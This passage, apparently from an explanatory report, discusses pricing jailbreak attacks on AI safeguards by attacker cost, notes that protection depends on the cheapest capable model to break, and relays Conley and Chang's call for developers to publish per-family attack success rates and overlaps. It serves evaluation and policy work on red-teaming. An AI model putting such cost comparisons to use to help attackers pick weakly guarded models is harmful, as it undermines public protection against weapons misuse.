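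A cost-based score shows which attackers a safeguard is likely to stop. A search costing $58 would deter almost nobody, while one costing well over $14,200 might deter an amateur but not a state. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more reliable for comparing models than as actual prices. A government concerned about weapons should also look beyond the highest-ranked models, because an attacker whom one model refuses can go to another. The public's protection therefore depends on whichever model is cheapest to break among those capable enough to help.

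Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish success rates for each attack family with every new model. Readers could then apply their own weights and identify the worst case. To assess the risk from a persistent attacker, they would also need to know how much the attacks overlap. Developers could publish the share of requests broken by each combination of families without releasing the prompts.
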